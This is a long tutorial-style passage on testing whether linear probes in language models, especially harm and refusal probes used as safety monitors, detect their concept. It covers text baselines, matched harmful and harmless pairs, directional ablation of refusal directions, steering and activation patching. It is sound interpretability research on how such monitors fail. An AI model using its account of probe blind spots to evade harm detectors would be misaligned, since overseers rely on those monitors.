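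Noël found that a word classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the 400 prompts used to score evaluation awareness. Half were multiple-choice questions and half were real user requests, so words like "choice" revealed the label. The classifier also reached 0.993 on a set of harmful and harmless instructions from research on refusal, where length alone gave 0.799. Noël points out that the comparison with the probes is unfair, because only the word classifier trained on labels from the scoring set. Still, a high score on either set is weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond wording.

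*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides a fairer comparison between probes and text-only classifiers. It uses XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. For example, the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" is paired with the unsafe prompt "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by the kind of wordplay or context involved, then trained the probes and text classifiers on seven groups and tested them on the eighth. The best text classifier, which counted short runs of characters, had an average AUROC of 0.728. Probes on four base models averaged 0.878 to 0.931 and scored higher than the text classifier on every group in every model.

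On XSTest, then, the probes clearly pick up on something beyond the words. Their advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. After training on XSTest, the text classifier scored 0.640 on OR-Bench and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. The probes' lead was 0.03 to 0.20, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, and for Llama-3.1-8B the confidence intervals overlapped. The probes may have partly learned how XSTest's harmless prompts are constructed, which would help little on prompts written by other people. It's therefore worth comparing the probes with the text classifier on at least one collection not used in training.

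A word counter can miss a choice of wording that affects every prompt in a group. Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of describing ordinary use, and put each combination around the same tasks. Directions from two separate halves of the tasks were almost identical when the wording was fixed, with a cosine of 0.9995, but the average cosine between directions from different wordings was 0.37. So a direction can look stable when the team resamples its prompts and still depend heavily on one sentence that the prompts all share. The team can check for this by writing several versions of that sentence and comparing the directions.

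### Probing a model that has barely trained

A network with random weights can't have learned what fraud is. If a probe on such a network does nearly as well as one on the finished model, the test prompts must differ in something simpler than fraud. A team can run this check on a randomly initialised copy of the model or on an early checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights from near the start of training.

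One example comes from Olmo 3 7B, a language model with checkpoints available from throughout its training. Researchers computed difference-of-means directions for seven kinds of harm, including hate speech and financial crime. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, with up to 1,000 training prompts for each kind. The safe prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions, shared across all seven kinds, which is itself a problem for tests on held-out concepts. On new prompts from the same two sources, AUROC was already around 0.9 close to initialisation and stayed near the maximum for the rest of training.

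The researchers attribute the result to a few tokens that distinguish the two collections. Even in an untrained model, the residual stream carries each token's embedding through the layers, so a linear probe can respond to particular words without the model having learned anything about them.

To test this, the researchers had a language model reword the test prompts. The early AUROC fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm but stayed close to the maximum for violence and privacy violations, so the rewording must have left other cues in place. Sentence structure seems to be one of them. In two other collections, the safe prompts were copies of harmful ones with only the harmful content replaced, and the AUROC near initialisation was close to chance. It rose again when the safe copies were also phrased differently.

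The finished model's directions still scored well on the rewritten prompts, so training did add something that the original test couldn't detect. A high score on an untrained network is therefore mainly a warning about the test prompts. Similarly, when Hewitt and Liang tested part-of-speech probes, a version of ELMo with untrained upper layers scored 96.3%, almost the same as the 96.6% from the real model's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words.

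### Training a probe without the concept

An ordinary probe may be relying on accidental cues if a second probe, trained without any examples of the concept, can also detect it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this in *Probing the Probes*, using 148 visual concepts and ResNet50, an image-recognition network. For the concept "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more horse-free images until it had wrongly flagged 50. Then they trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from the original 50 horse-free images, and tested it on pictures of horses.

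Averaged over all the concepts, these second probes were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. They kept about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over chance without any examples of the concept. The second horse probe, for instance, might have learned to detect fields and fences. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

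Part of that similarity comes from the method, because the first probe selected the second one's training images. Even if the first direction were mostly right, a second probe trained on its false alarms would point in roughly the same direction. The ordinary probes were also fairly weak, and image networks may differ from language models. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat accuracy as proof that a probe has found its concept.

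A team could run the same check on a fraud probe by training a second probe with wrongly flagged safe prompts labelled as "fraud". The team should worry if the second probe detects real fraud almost as well as the original. The check needs many safe prompts, since a probe with a 2% false-positive rate produces only 50 false alarms from about 2,500 of them. Reading the false alarms is useful in any case, because they may share an obvious feature.

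### Testing on harmless requests that sound harmful

A probe's false-positive rate can depend heavily on the choice of safe test prompts. At the default threshold of zero, the four probes in Tsatsos's study flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A team that used only Alpaca for its safe test prompts would have missed this higher false-positive rate.

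The threshold didn't carry over well either. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench ones. Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe still works on later models built from the same base model. For reasoning models trained on another model's outputs, the AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.011, although the difference-of-means direction had turned by 31 to 35 degrees. But the unchanged probes now flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so a stable AUROC on one collection didn't guarantee a stable false-positive rate on another.

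An even harder test uses matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) gives the example of adapting a malicious program for an attack and analysing the same program during an authorised investigation. Schwarz fitted difference-of-means directions for five models on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, much as Llorente-Saguer had done, and set thresholds to catch about 95% of harmful requests. The AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on new AdvBench prompts and the safe half of XSTest, but fell to 0.701 to 0.860 on the main test set of 70 matched pairs. Across the five models, the unchanged thresholds caught 66 to 70 of the harmful requests in these pairs, but also flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless ones, compared with at most 3 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts.

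Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. But an alarm has to use one threshold for all requests, so ranking each pair correctly is not enough. If the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 in one pair and 5 and 4 in another, any threshold low enough to catch the 5 also flags the 8. Choosing new thresholds on some of the matched pairs and testing them on the rest still left an average error of 23% to 33%, counting missed harmful requests and false alarms equally. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, had the opposite problem, flagging at most 21% of the harmless requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

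A layer can contain the relevant information even when a probe does poorly on matched pairs. In the three models where Schwarz trained new classifiers on matched pairs, they reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on unseen pairs. Less tailored training data may also help. Covariance-corrected differences of means, fitted to about 3,000 requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories, reached 0.945 to 0.974 without training on any of the pairs. That experiment also changed the chat template and the pooling rule, so the improvement can't be attributed to the training requests alone.

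Even matched pairs need a text-only baseline. Schwarz's text-only classifiers reached about 0.95 when they were trained on some of the 70 pairs and tested on the others. Language models had drafted the requests, and the harmful and harmless halves evidently still differed in wording. Training the classifiers on AdvBench and Alpaca instead did not reveal this difference, as they then scored only 0.535 to 0.567 on the pairs. An automated judge also found the two requests in a pair similar in form only 72% of the time. A probe trained on these pairs could therefore have learned the drafting models' habits, so its score of 0.98 has to be compared with 0.95 rather than with the chance level of 0.5.

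## Removing the direction with a forward hook

A probe can pass all the earlier checks even if the model never uses the direction that the probe reads. To test whether the model uses that direction, a team can remove it while the model runs and see whether the model's behavior changes. Arditi and colleagues used this test in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) and found that refusals in the chat models they studied depended largely on one direction.

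### How the hook works

During data collection, the forward hook only copied the layer's output. A hook can also return a changed output, and the rest of the model then computes with the changed numbers. For directional ablation, the hook subtracts the activation's projection onto the direction. In simplified code, for a probe at layer 20:

```
w = w / length(w)

def hook(h):                     # h = activation of one token
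    return h - dot(h, w) * w

normal  = run(model, prompts)
ablated = run(model, prompts, hook at layer 20)
compare(normal, ablated)
```

Suppose a token has the activation $h = (2, 1, 2)$ and the direction is $w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The score is $1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2$, so the hook subtracts $2w$:

$$h' = (2, 1, 2) - (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, -0.6, 2)$$

The new score is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$.

The first line of the code, which scales the direction to unit length, is easy to leave out. Suppose the probe's raw weights are $(3, 4, 0)$, which point the same way as the unit direction but have length 5. Without the first line, the hook would return $(-28, -39, 2)$, whose score on the unit direction is $-48$. The program would run without an error, but the model would probably produce nonsense, which a team could mistake for a large causal effect.

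The hook usually changes every token position. If it changed only the last one, attention in later layers could still copy the information from the earlier tokens of the request.

### Choosing the behaviour before the run

The team should decide what to measure before it runs the ablation. If it tests ten unrelated behaviours at the usual 5% level, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant effect even if the ablation does nothing.

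Refusal is an imperfect measure of a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, because a model can refuse a request that it represents as harmless, or accept one that it represents as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found both cases in three chat models. For harmful requests that the models accepted, activations at the last token of the request mostly resembled those of refused harmful requests, while activations at the end of the chat template mostly resembled those of accepted harmless requests. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar value, 0.16, for the newer GPT-OSS.

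Zhao and colleagues measured the model's own judgement more directly. They asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This wording separates harmfulness from refusal. Steering towards refusal should produce "No", because refusals often begin that way, while steering towards harmfulness should produce "Certainly".

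They tested this by adding each direction to the activations. The models began to answer "Certainly" about harmless requests with the harmfulness direction added, but generally kept answering "No" with the refusal direction. The same question can also test ablation. If the model uses the probe's direction to judge harm, it should answer "Certainly" about fewer harmful requests after ablation.

Counting answers can miss smaller effects, so it helps to record the log-odds as well. If the log-odds of "Certainly" over "No" fall from 3 to 1, the probability of "Certainly" falls from 95% to 73% (considering only these two answers), but the model's top answer stays the same.

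A model damaged by the ablation might answer "No" to everything, which would look as if it no longer recognised harm. So the team also needs to check for damage, for example by measuring accuracy on unrelated questions in the same format. Half of these should have "Certainly" as the right answer, as in "Is Lima in Peru?" If the ablated model answers "No" to those too, the ablation has done something other than remove its judgement of harm.

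The test also has to measure the model's behaviour rather than the probe's output. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri et al., 2026) describes subtracting a multiple $\alpha$ of a probe's unit direction from activations that the probe had correctly classified as unsafe. When the same probe classified the altered activations, nearly all of them flipped to "safe" once $\alpha$ was large enough, while random directions had a negligible effect. Subtracting $\alpha$ times the direction lowers the probe's output by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$ on every input, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector, so a large enough $\alpha$ flips any linear classifier. A random direction does little because it is nearly at right angles to $w$. The paper concludes that the direction is causally involved in the model's decisions, but the model never ran on the altered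 activations, so the result would have been the same if the model ignored the direction completely.

### Zero or the mean

Setting the score to zero isn't always neutral, because later layers may never have received that value during training. If harmful requests score 9 on average and harmless ones 5, for example, the ablation changes every score to 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this objection to setting whole components of a model to zero.

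Mean ablation replaces the score with an average, $m$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w + m\,w$$

In the worked example, $m = 0.5$ would give $(1.1, -0.2, 2)$. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean ablation of a component deletes the information that varies across inputs and keeps what is constant. Mean ablation of a direction does the same, because every request ends up with the same score.

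The average $m$ depends on which prompts are used to compute it. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, $m$ would be 7 in the example above. With only harmless requests, it would be 5, and the edit would move a typical harmful request to a typical harmless score. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of the second kind, which sets the score to its harmless baseline.

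Zero ablation can also enlarge the parts of the activation it leaves in place, because it shortens the vector and transformer layers rescale their input before using it. In the worked example, the length falls from 3 to 2.24. After rescaling to length 1, the third number is 0.89 instead of 0.67, although the direction has a zero there. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared ways of ablating attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention step, and found that zero ablation changed the length of the residual stream most. Removing one direction among thousands usually changes the length much less, unless all prompts have a large score on it.

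Mean ablation isn't always gentler than zero ablation, however. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units in image-recognition networks to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. Running both takes little extra work. If the model's judgements change only with zero ablation, the cause may be that zero is an unusual value along the direction.

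### One layer or all layers

With a hook only at layer 20, a later layer can write the direction back into the residual stream, for instance after detecting from other information that the request is harmful. A hook at every layer removes the direction each time. However, the team fitted the direction at layer 20, and it may represent something quite different at layer 5, so removing it everywhere could damage unrelated abilities.

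Removing the direction only at layer 20 tests more directly whether the model uses what the probe reads there. If this has no effect, removing the direction at all layers is a useful follow-up, because a later layer may have restored it. The damage check matters more for the all-layer removal because it changes the model in many more places.

### Controls for the ablation

Removing almost anything from a model may change some answers, so the standard control is to repeat the experiment with random directions. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used this control in a steering experiment, where they added a direction to the activations instead of removing one. They tried to stop Gemma 2-2B-it, a small chat model, from wrapping its JSON output in code-formatting marks. The chosen direction worked on every query, and none of 100 random directions of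 the same length had any effect.

A random vector of equal length is a fair control for steering, because the length of the added vector determines how much the activation changes. In an ablation, the size of the change depends on the activation's projection onto the removed direction. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space accounts for only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length on average, so removing it barely changes anything. Removing a probe's direction might do more damage simply because the activations vary more along it.

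The better control for ablation is a set of random directions with similar variance to the probe's direction. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied small sequence models trained on tasks such as counting brackets, and chose random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. A model never lost more than 0.4% of its above-chance accuracy when these directions were removed, so the amount of variance removed couldn't explain any large drop caused by removing the probe's direction.

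The effect of random directions isn't always so small. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know". On questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the chosen direction raised the share of such answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while a random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Among wrong answers where the model had given the correct one in at least one of five other attempts, the chosen direction corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, and a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Without the random direction for comparison, steering might have seemed to retrieve forgotten facts in the first model.

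They also compared directions at strengths that had the same average side effect, which they measured as the change in the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences. Their measure was Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are unchanged. Matching the side effect matters because a strong enough push in any direction breaks the model. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), random pushes began to damage the model at strength 2, where strength 1 was the average natural shift under study, so the paper reports only strengths up to 1.

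Tests on neutral text miss some kinds of damage, so the team should also read some of the outputs. In the running example, a simple check for coherence is the share of answers that are neither "Certainly" nor "No". If this share rises from 1% to 30%, a fall in "Certainly" answers is weak evidence about harm.

The change also needs a confidence interval. Suppose the model normally answers "Certainly" to 180 of 200 harmful requests, but to only 150 after the ablation. Of the individual answers, 34 changed to "No" and 4 changed the other way. The fall is 15 percentage points, and its standard error is

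$$\frac{\sqrt{34 + 4 - (34-4)^2/200}}{200} \approx 0.029$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 21 points. The calculation uses both answers to each request, because the same requests appear in both runs. A bootstrap does the same job by repeatedly drawing 200 requests with replacement and recalculating the change. If several requests share a template, they should be drawn together, much as Sadeghi and Becker kept each question together with all its answers.

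If removing any of 100 random directions with equal variance lowers the count by at most 3 points, and accuracy on unrelated questions stays the same, the team has good evidence that the model uses the probe's direction to judge harm. If removing the probe's direction doesn't lower the count, the result is harder to interpret because other directions may carry the same information, so the team needs a refit check.

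### Two errors that cause no error message

The probe and the hook may use different vectors. Jiang describes how this can happen in Mamba, a type of language model without attention. Each Mamba block returns its own output and the earlier residual stream separately, and the stream after the block is their sum. Code that saves only the earlier stream omits the current block's output. Its vectors differed from the correct ones by 31% in the middle of the model and by over 90% at either end.

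A similar error can occur with transformers. In the GPT-NeoX family, the last entry in the software's list of hidden states is taken after the final normalisation, but a hook on the last layer changes the vector before that step. To catch such errors, the team can run one prompt and check that the vector saved for the probe matches the one that reaches the hook. It can then recompute the score just after the hook and check that it is zero, or $m$ for mean ablation.

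The other error is to convert the weights wrongly after training on standardised activations. Each weight has to be divided by its dimension's standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 10 and 0.1 and the probe's standardised weights are $(1, 1)$, the correct direction is proportional to $(0.1, 10)$. If the team forgets to divide, it removes $(1, 1)$, which is 44 degrees off. If it multiplies instead, it removes $(10, 0.1)$, which is almost at right angles to the correct direction. The ablation would then leave nearly all of the signal the probe detects in place, and the team might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

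Even the correct conversion can produce a direction that is hard to test. Dividing by a small standard deviation gives a large weight to a number that hardly varies, so removing the direction may barely change the activations. Jiang saw this in a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. On average, the activations had no more variance along the probe's direction than along a random one, and removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. Jiang therefore sets aside single-direction results when the variance along the probe's direction is less than three times the variance along a random one.

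### Why steering can work when ablation doesn't

Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction, $h + \alpha w$, while ablation removes whatever amount is already there. Suppose a later layer uses a weighted sum $r \cdot h$ to judge harm. Steering changes that sum by $\alpha(r \cdot w)$, and zero ablation changes it by $-(h \cdot w)(r \cdot w)$. Neither changes the sum if $r$ and $w$ are at right angles. Otherwise the two changes can differ greatly in size, because the team chooses $\alpha$ but the prompt determines $h \cdot w$. If $h \cdot w$ ordinarily lies between $-1$ and $1$ and the team steers with $\alpha = 15$, steering changes the sum at least 15 times as much as ablation does. Steering can then change the model's answer even though ordinary differences along the direction have almost no influence on it.

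A direction that detects a concept perfectly can also be poor for steering. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real and invented places, people and facts. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe and the difference of means each separated the real from the invented with an AUROC of 1.000. The model often made up answers about the invented ones, so the researchers added the difference of means, hoping the model would decline to answer. It declined less often and made up more answers. They suggest that the direction had captured differences in how the prompts were built.

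Sadeghi and Becker found a less extreme gap when they compared directions lying between the covariance-corrected probe and the plain difference of means. At the same level of side effects, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means for truthfulness, and about the same effect for sentiment. In 59 of 60 cases across ten layers in three models, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe direction was.

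One explanation is that probes also pick up parts of the activation that have little influence on later layers. As a remedy, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested restricting probes to the directions that most influence later layers. Steering improved by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, with Qwen and Mistral in between. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

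### Detecting, steering and removing compared

In 2026, one researcher ran all three tests on the same directions, covering four model families and two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The work appeared online without peer review. Each direction came from either the difference of means or logistic regression. The author reports that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and that stronger steering always produced a larger change. Removing the directions was much less reliable, as the author's summary table shows for three of the four families:

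| Model and behaviour | Did removing the difference of means reduce the behaviour? | Did removing the logistic-regression direction reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No, it rose by 3 points | Yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No (AUROC 0.49) | No at three of four checkpoints |

Mistral's score of 0.49 is hard to reconcile with the claim that every direction reached at least 0.91. That score is no better than chance, so the failed removal doesn't show that a direction can be a good detector without affecting the model's behaviour. The Gemma and sycophancy results are more informative, and they favour opposite methods. A team that tests only one kind of direction could therefore miss one that does affect behaviour.

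The author's explanation is that a difference of means can combine a part the model uses with a confound, such as formality or prompt length. If the confound dominates, ablation mostly removes it and leaves the useful part in place. To test this, the author found the direction along which prompts with the same label varied most, removed it from the data, and fitted the difference of means again. On Gemma-2, the new direction had a cosine of 0.54 with the old one, and ablating the new direction lowered refusal by 17 points. On Mistral, the cosine was only 0.12, which suggests the original direction was almost entirely confound. For sycophancy on Llama-3, where the original direction had already worked, the cosine was 1.00.

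Confounds of this kind occur in harm directions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction as the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions at their last token. The harmful instructions ended in a word 84% of the time, compared with 19% for the harmless ones. In 71 of 75 training runs, the last token explained the scores on the harm direction. Removing such a direction might mostly delete information about whether an instruction ends in punctuation.

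The three-way comparison proposes keeping the original difference of means if its cosine with the refitted version is at least 0.80, and using the refitted version otherwise. The rule also raises an alarm if removing the chosen direction doesn't clearly have the expected effect. It was correct in all 22 cases, finding a working direction in 17 and raising an alarm in 5. But the author chose the threshold using those same cases, so this is weak evidence that the rule would work on another behaviour, which is the claim the author is least confident in.

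## Patching activations from one run into another

Activation patching can show whether information is enough to produce a behaviour, which ablation can't do because it takes the information away. The team runs the model on two prompts, saves activations from one run and inserts them into the other. Unlike an ablation, a patch uses a value that the model computed for another real prompt.

### The two runs

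The requests "Write a letter to cheat my grandmother" and "Write a letter to thank my grandmother" differ in one word. After each one, the team asks the model whether the request could cause harm, as in the ablation test. The team records the logit difference, which is the model's raw output (logit) for "Certainly" minus its logit for "No". This equals the log-odds between the two answers.

The experiment takes three runs:

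1. Run the harmful prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the harmless prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the harmless prompt again with one activation replaced by the saved one, and record the logit difference.

If the third run moves towards "Certainly", the inserted activation was sufficient to restore at least part of the judgement of harm in an otherwise harmless prompt. Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the other "corrupted", so here the clean prompt is the harmful one.

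The reverse experiment inserts activations from the harmless run into the harmful one and checks whether the judgement disappears. Like ablation, this tests whether the model needs the information, but it is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Zeroing an activation might ruin the answer because the activation encoded the landmark, the language of the sentence or the fact that it asks for a place. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation changes only the language. Without a suitable matching prompt, a team has to use ablation instead. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, includes zero ablation for such cases.

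Restoring and disrupting activations can identify different components. Suppose the model classifies a request as harmful only if one component detects deceit and another detects a victim, and the harmless version of the request contains neither. Restoring one component has no effect because the other still detects nothing, while disrupting either one prevents the harmful classification. If either component is enough alone, restoring either one produces the harmful classification, but disrupting only one has no effect. A team that patches in only one direction could therefore miss components that matter.

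The earlier layers matter even when a patch at layer 20 restores the answer, because they computed the inserted activation. If the team replaces the activations at every token of layer 20, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the harmful run, so the answer must be the same. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that this holds at any layer when the two prompts have the same length and their tokens line up. Such a patch is a good test of the code, but it can't show where the model represents harm.

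### The patching score

Raw logit differences are hard to compare between pairs of prompts, so researchers rescale them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 for the harmful prompt and −5 for the harmless one. If inserting a harmful activation into the harmless run raises the logit difference from −5 to 1, the score is $(1+5)/(3+5) = 0.75$, so the patch restored three quarters of the gap. If the reverse patch lowers the harmful run's logit difference from 3 to 1, the score is also 0.75, but the patch removed only a quarter of the gap. Scores below 0 and above 1 are possible.

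For a set of pairs, it's safer to average the numerator and the denominator separately before dividing, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do. Otherwise, one pair with a change of 1 and a gap of 0.1 scores 10 and can dominate the average.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends logit differences as the metric. Probabilities exaggerate some effects and hide others. A rise of 2 in the log-odds takes "Certainly" from 27% to 73% if it starts at −1, but only from 0.7% to 4.7% if it starts at −5. Probabilities can also hide components that work against the behaviour. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, an attention head in the small language model GPT-2 pushed the model away from the correct name. That name's probability was already only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so it could fall very little. The head's effect on the probability, −0.022, didn't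 stand out from those of other heads, but its effect on the logit difference did.

Logit differences can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, because a patch that damages the model can bring the two logits closer together. In the example above, a model that could no longer tell the answers apart would have a logit difference of 0 and a score of $5/8 = 0.625$, which looks like a successful restoration. The team should check the probability of each answer separately. If "No" became less likely but "Certainly" didn't become more likely, the patch may only have damaged the model.

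### Choosing the corrupted prompt

An older way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing those tokens with similar ones. When they looked for the feed-forward layers that help GPT-2 XL recall facts, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacement did.

The noise seems to break parts of the model unrelated to the missing information. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". On normal sentences, the attention heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When a name was replaced, they followed the same pattern with the two names' roles exchanged, but with noise they split their attention almost evenly between the names (0.26 and 0.21). Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement over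 noise wherever possible. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on tasks such as factual recall, name prediction and arithmetic. They did not test harmful requests, but their reason for avoiding noise should apply there too.

A matched pair already provides a replacement of this kind, but the choice of replacement determines what the experiment can find. If the pair swaps "cheat" for "thank", a patch may transfer the judgement of harm, the identity of the verb, or both. Other pairs can keep the verb and change the victim or the purpose. Patching between two harmful requests with different verbs is a useful control, because the verb changes while the judgement should stay the same.

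### Sweeping over layers and tokens

The team repeats the patch at each layer and token to find where the relevant information is. With 32 layers and ten tokens, this takes 320 patched runs per pair and produces a grid of scores. In a language model that processes text from left to right, the activations before the first changed word are identical in both runs, so their scores must be exactly zero.

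The token position where patching affects the output typically shifts between layers. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on pairs of film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, patching either word moved the model's verdict about half as far as patching the whole layer. In later layers, the effect moved to the last token. Researchers who probe the last token at layer 20 should therefore also patch the whole activation there, to test whether the model has passed any relevant information to that position.

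Some studies patch the feed-forward outputs of several neighbouring layers at once. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on factual recall, patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers produced peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as large as the sums of the effects from patching the layers one at a time. Because layers can work together, a peak reflects the combined effect of the whole window, not just its middle layer. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers.

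As with a probe's layer, the team should choose the location on one set of pairs and report its score on another.

### Patching only the probe's direction

A whole activation contains much more than the probe reads. To test only the probe's direction, the team changes the score on that direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

$$h' = h + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h)\cdot w\big)\,w$$

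Here $h$ is the activation in the current run and $h_{\text{source}}$ is the one from the other run. Take $h = (2, 1, 2)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ from the ablation example, and let $h_{\text{source}} = (1, -2, 5)$. Their scores are 2 and −1, so the patch adds $-3w$ to $h$. The result is $(0.2, -1.4, 2)$, which has the same score as $h_{\text{source}}$, −1.

The new score is an ordinary value, since the model produced it for the other prompt. But the combination of this score with the rest of $h$ may be one that the model never produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how misleading this can be with a network of only three hidden neurons. It takes a number $x$ and returns the same number:

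$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 = x$$

Neuron 1 varies with the input, but its output weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the output. Neuron 2 has a large output weight, but its activation is always 0. Only neuron 3 carries information from the input to the output.

We now patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out neuron 3. With $x = 1$ in the current run and $x = 5$ in the source run, the activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. Their scores on $v$ differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the input had been 5.

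The difference between the two scores comes entirely from neuron 1. The patch writes half of that difference into neuron 2, which affects the output but never varies in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues call such a route a dormant pathway. Patching neuron 1, neuron 2, or both in full would leave the output at 1, because neuron 2 is 0 in both runs. Ablating $v$ doesn't expose the problem, because it turns $(1,0,1)$ into $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and the output falls to 0, as it would if the network used $v$.

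### Testing for a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. To find a direction that encodes the order of the two names, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer in the intended way. They applied DAS to the hidden neurons of the feed-forward network in layer 8, which contributes little to this task according to earlier research.

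Patching along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a logit difference, by 46.7% on average. A 100% reduction would mean that on average the model no longer prefers either name, so this percentage is a different measure from the patching score above. Patching all the hidden neurons at once also patches this direction, yet it gave −8%, a slightly stronger preference for the right name.

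To find out why, they split the direction into a part that affects the layer's output and a part that doesn't. The output weights turn the activations of 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output. If the model used the direction, patching along only the part that affects the output should have worked about as well as patching along the whole direction, but its effect was only 13.5%. The part that doesn't affect the output also separated the two name orders much more clearly than the other part, similar to neuron 1 in the small network.

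The results were very different in the residual stream, where a direction trained after layer 8 had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 127.5% for its readable part and 123.6% for the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, where most safety probes are trained. However, the readable part is harder to define there, because they found no part of this residual stream that all later components ignore. They defined it using three attention heads already known to matter for the task, and a team studying harm usually doesn't have a list of such heads.

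### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that inputs naturally cause variation that later weights don't use, and that a direction that includes some of this variation may still be a good description of the network.

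Their main example is neuron 3, the one that carries the signal. Its direction $(0,0,1)$ splits into an unreadable part $(0,-0.4,0.8)$ and a readable part $(0,0.4,0.2)$. By their calculation, patching with the readable part alone produces only 20% of the intended change, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject neuron 3's direction.

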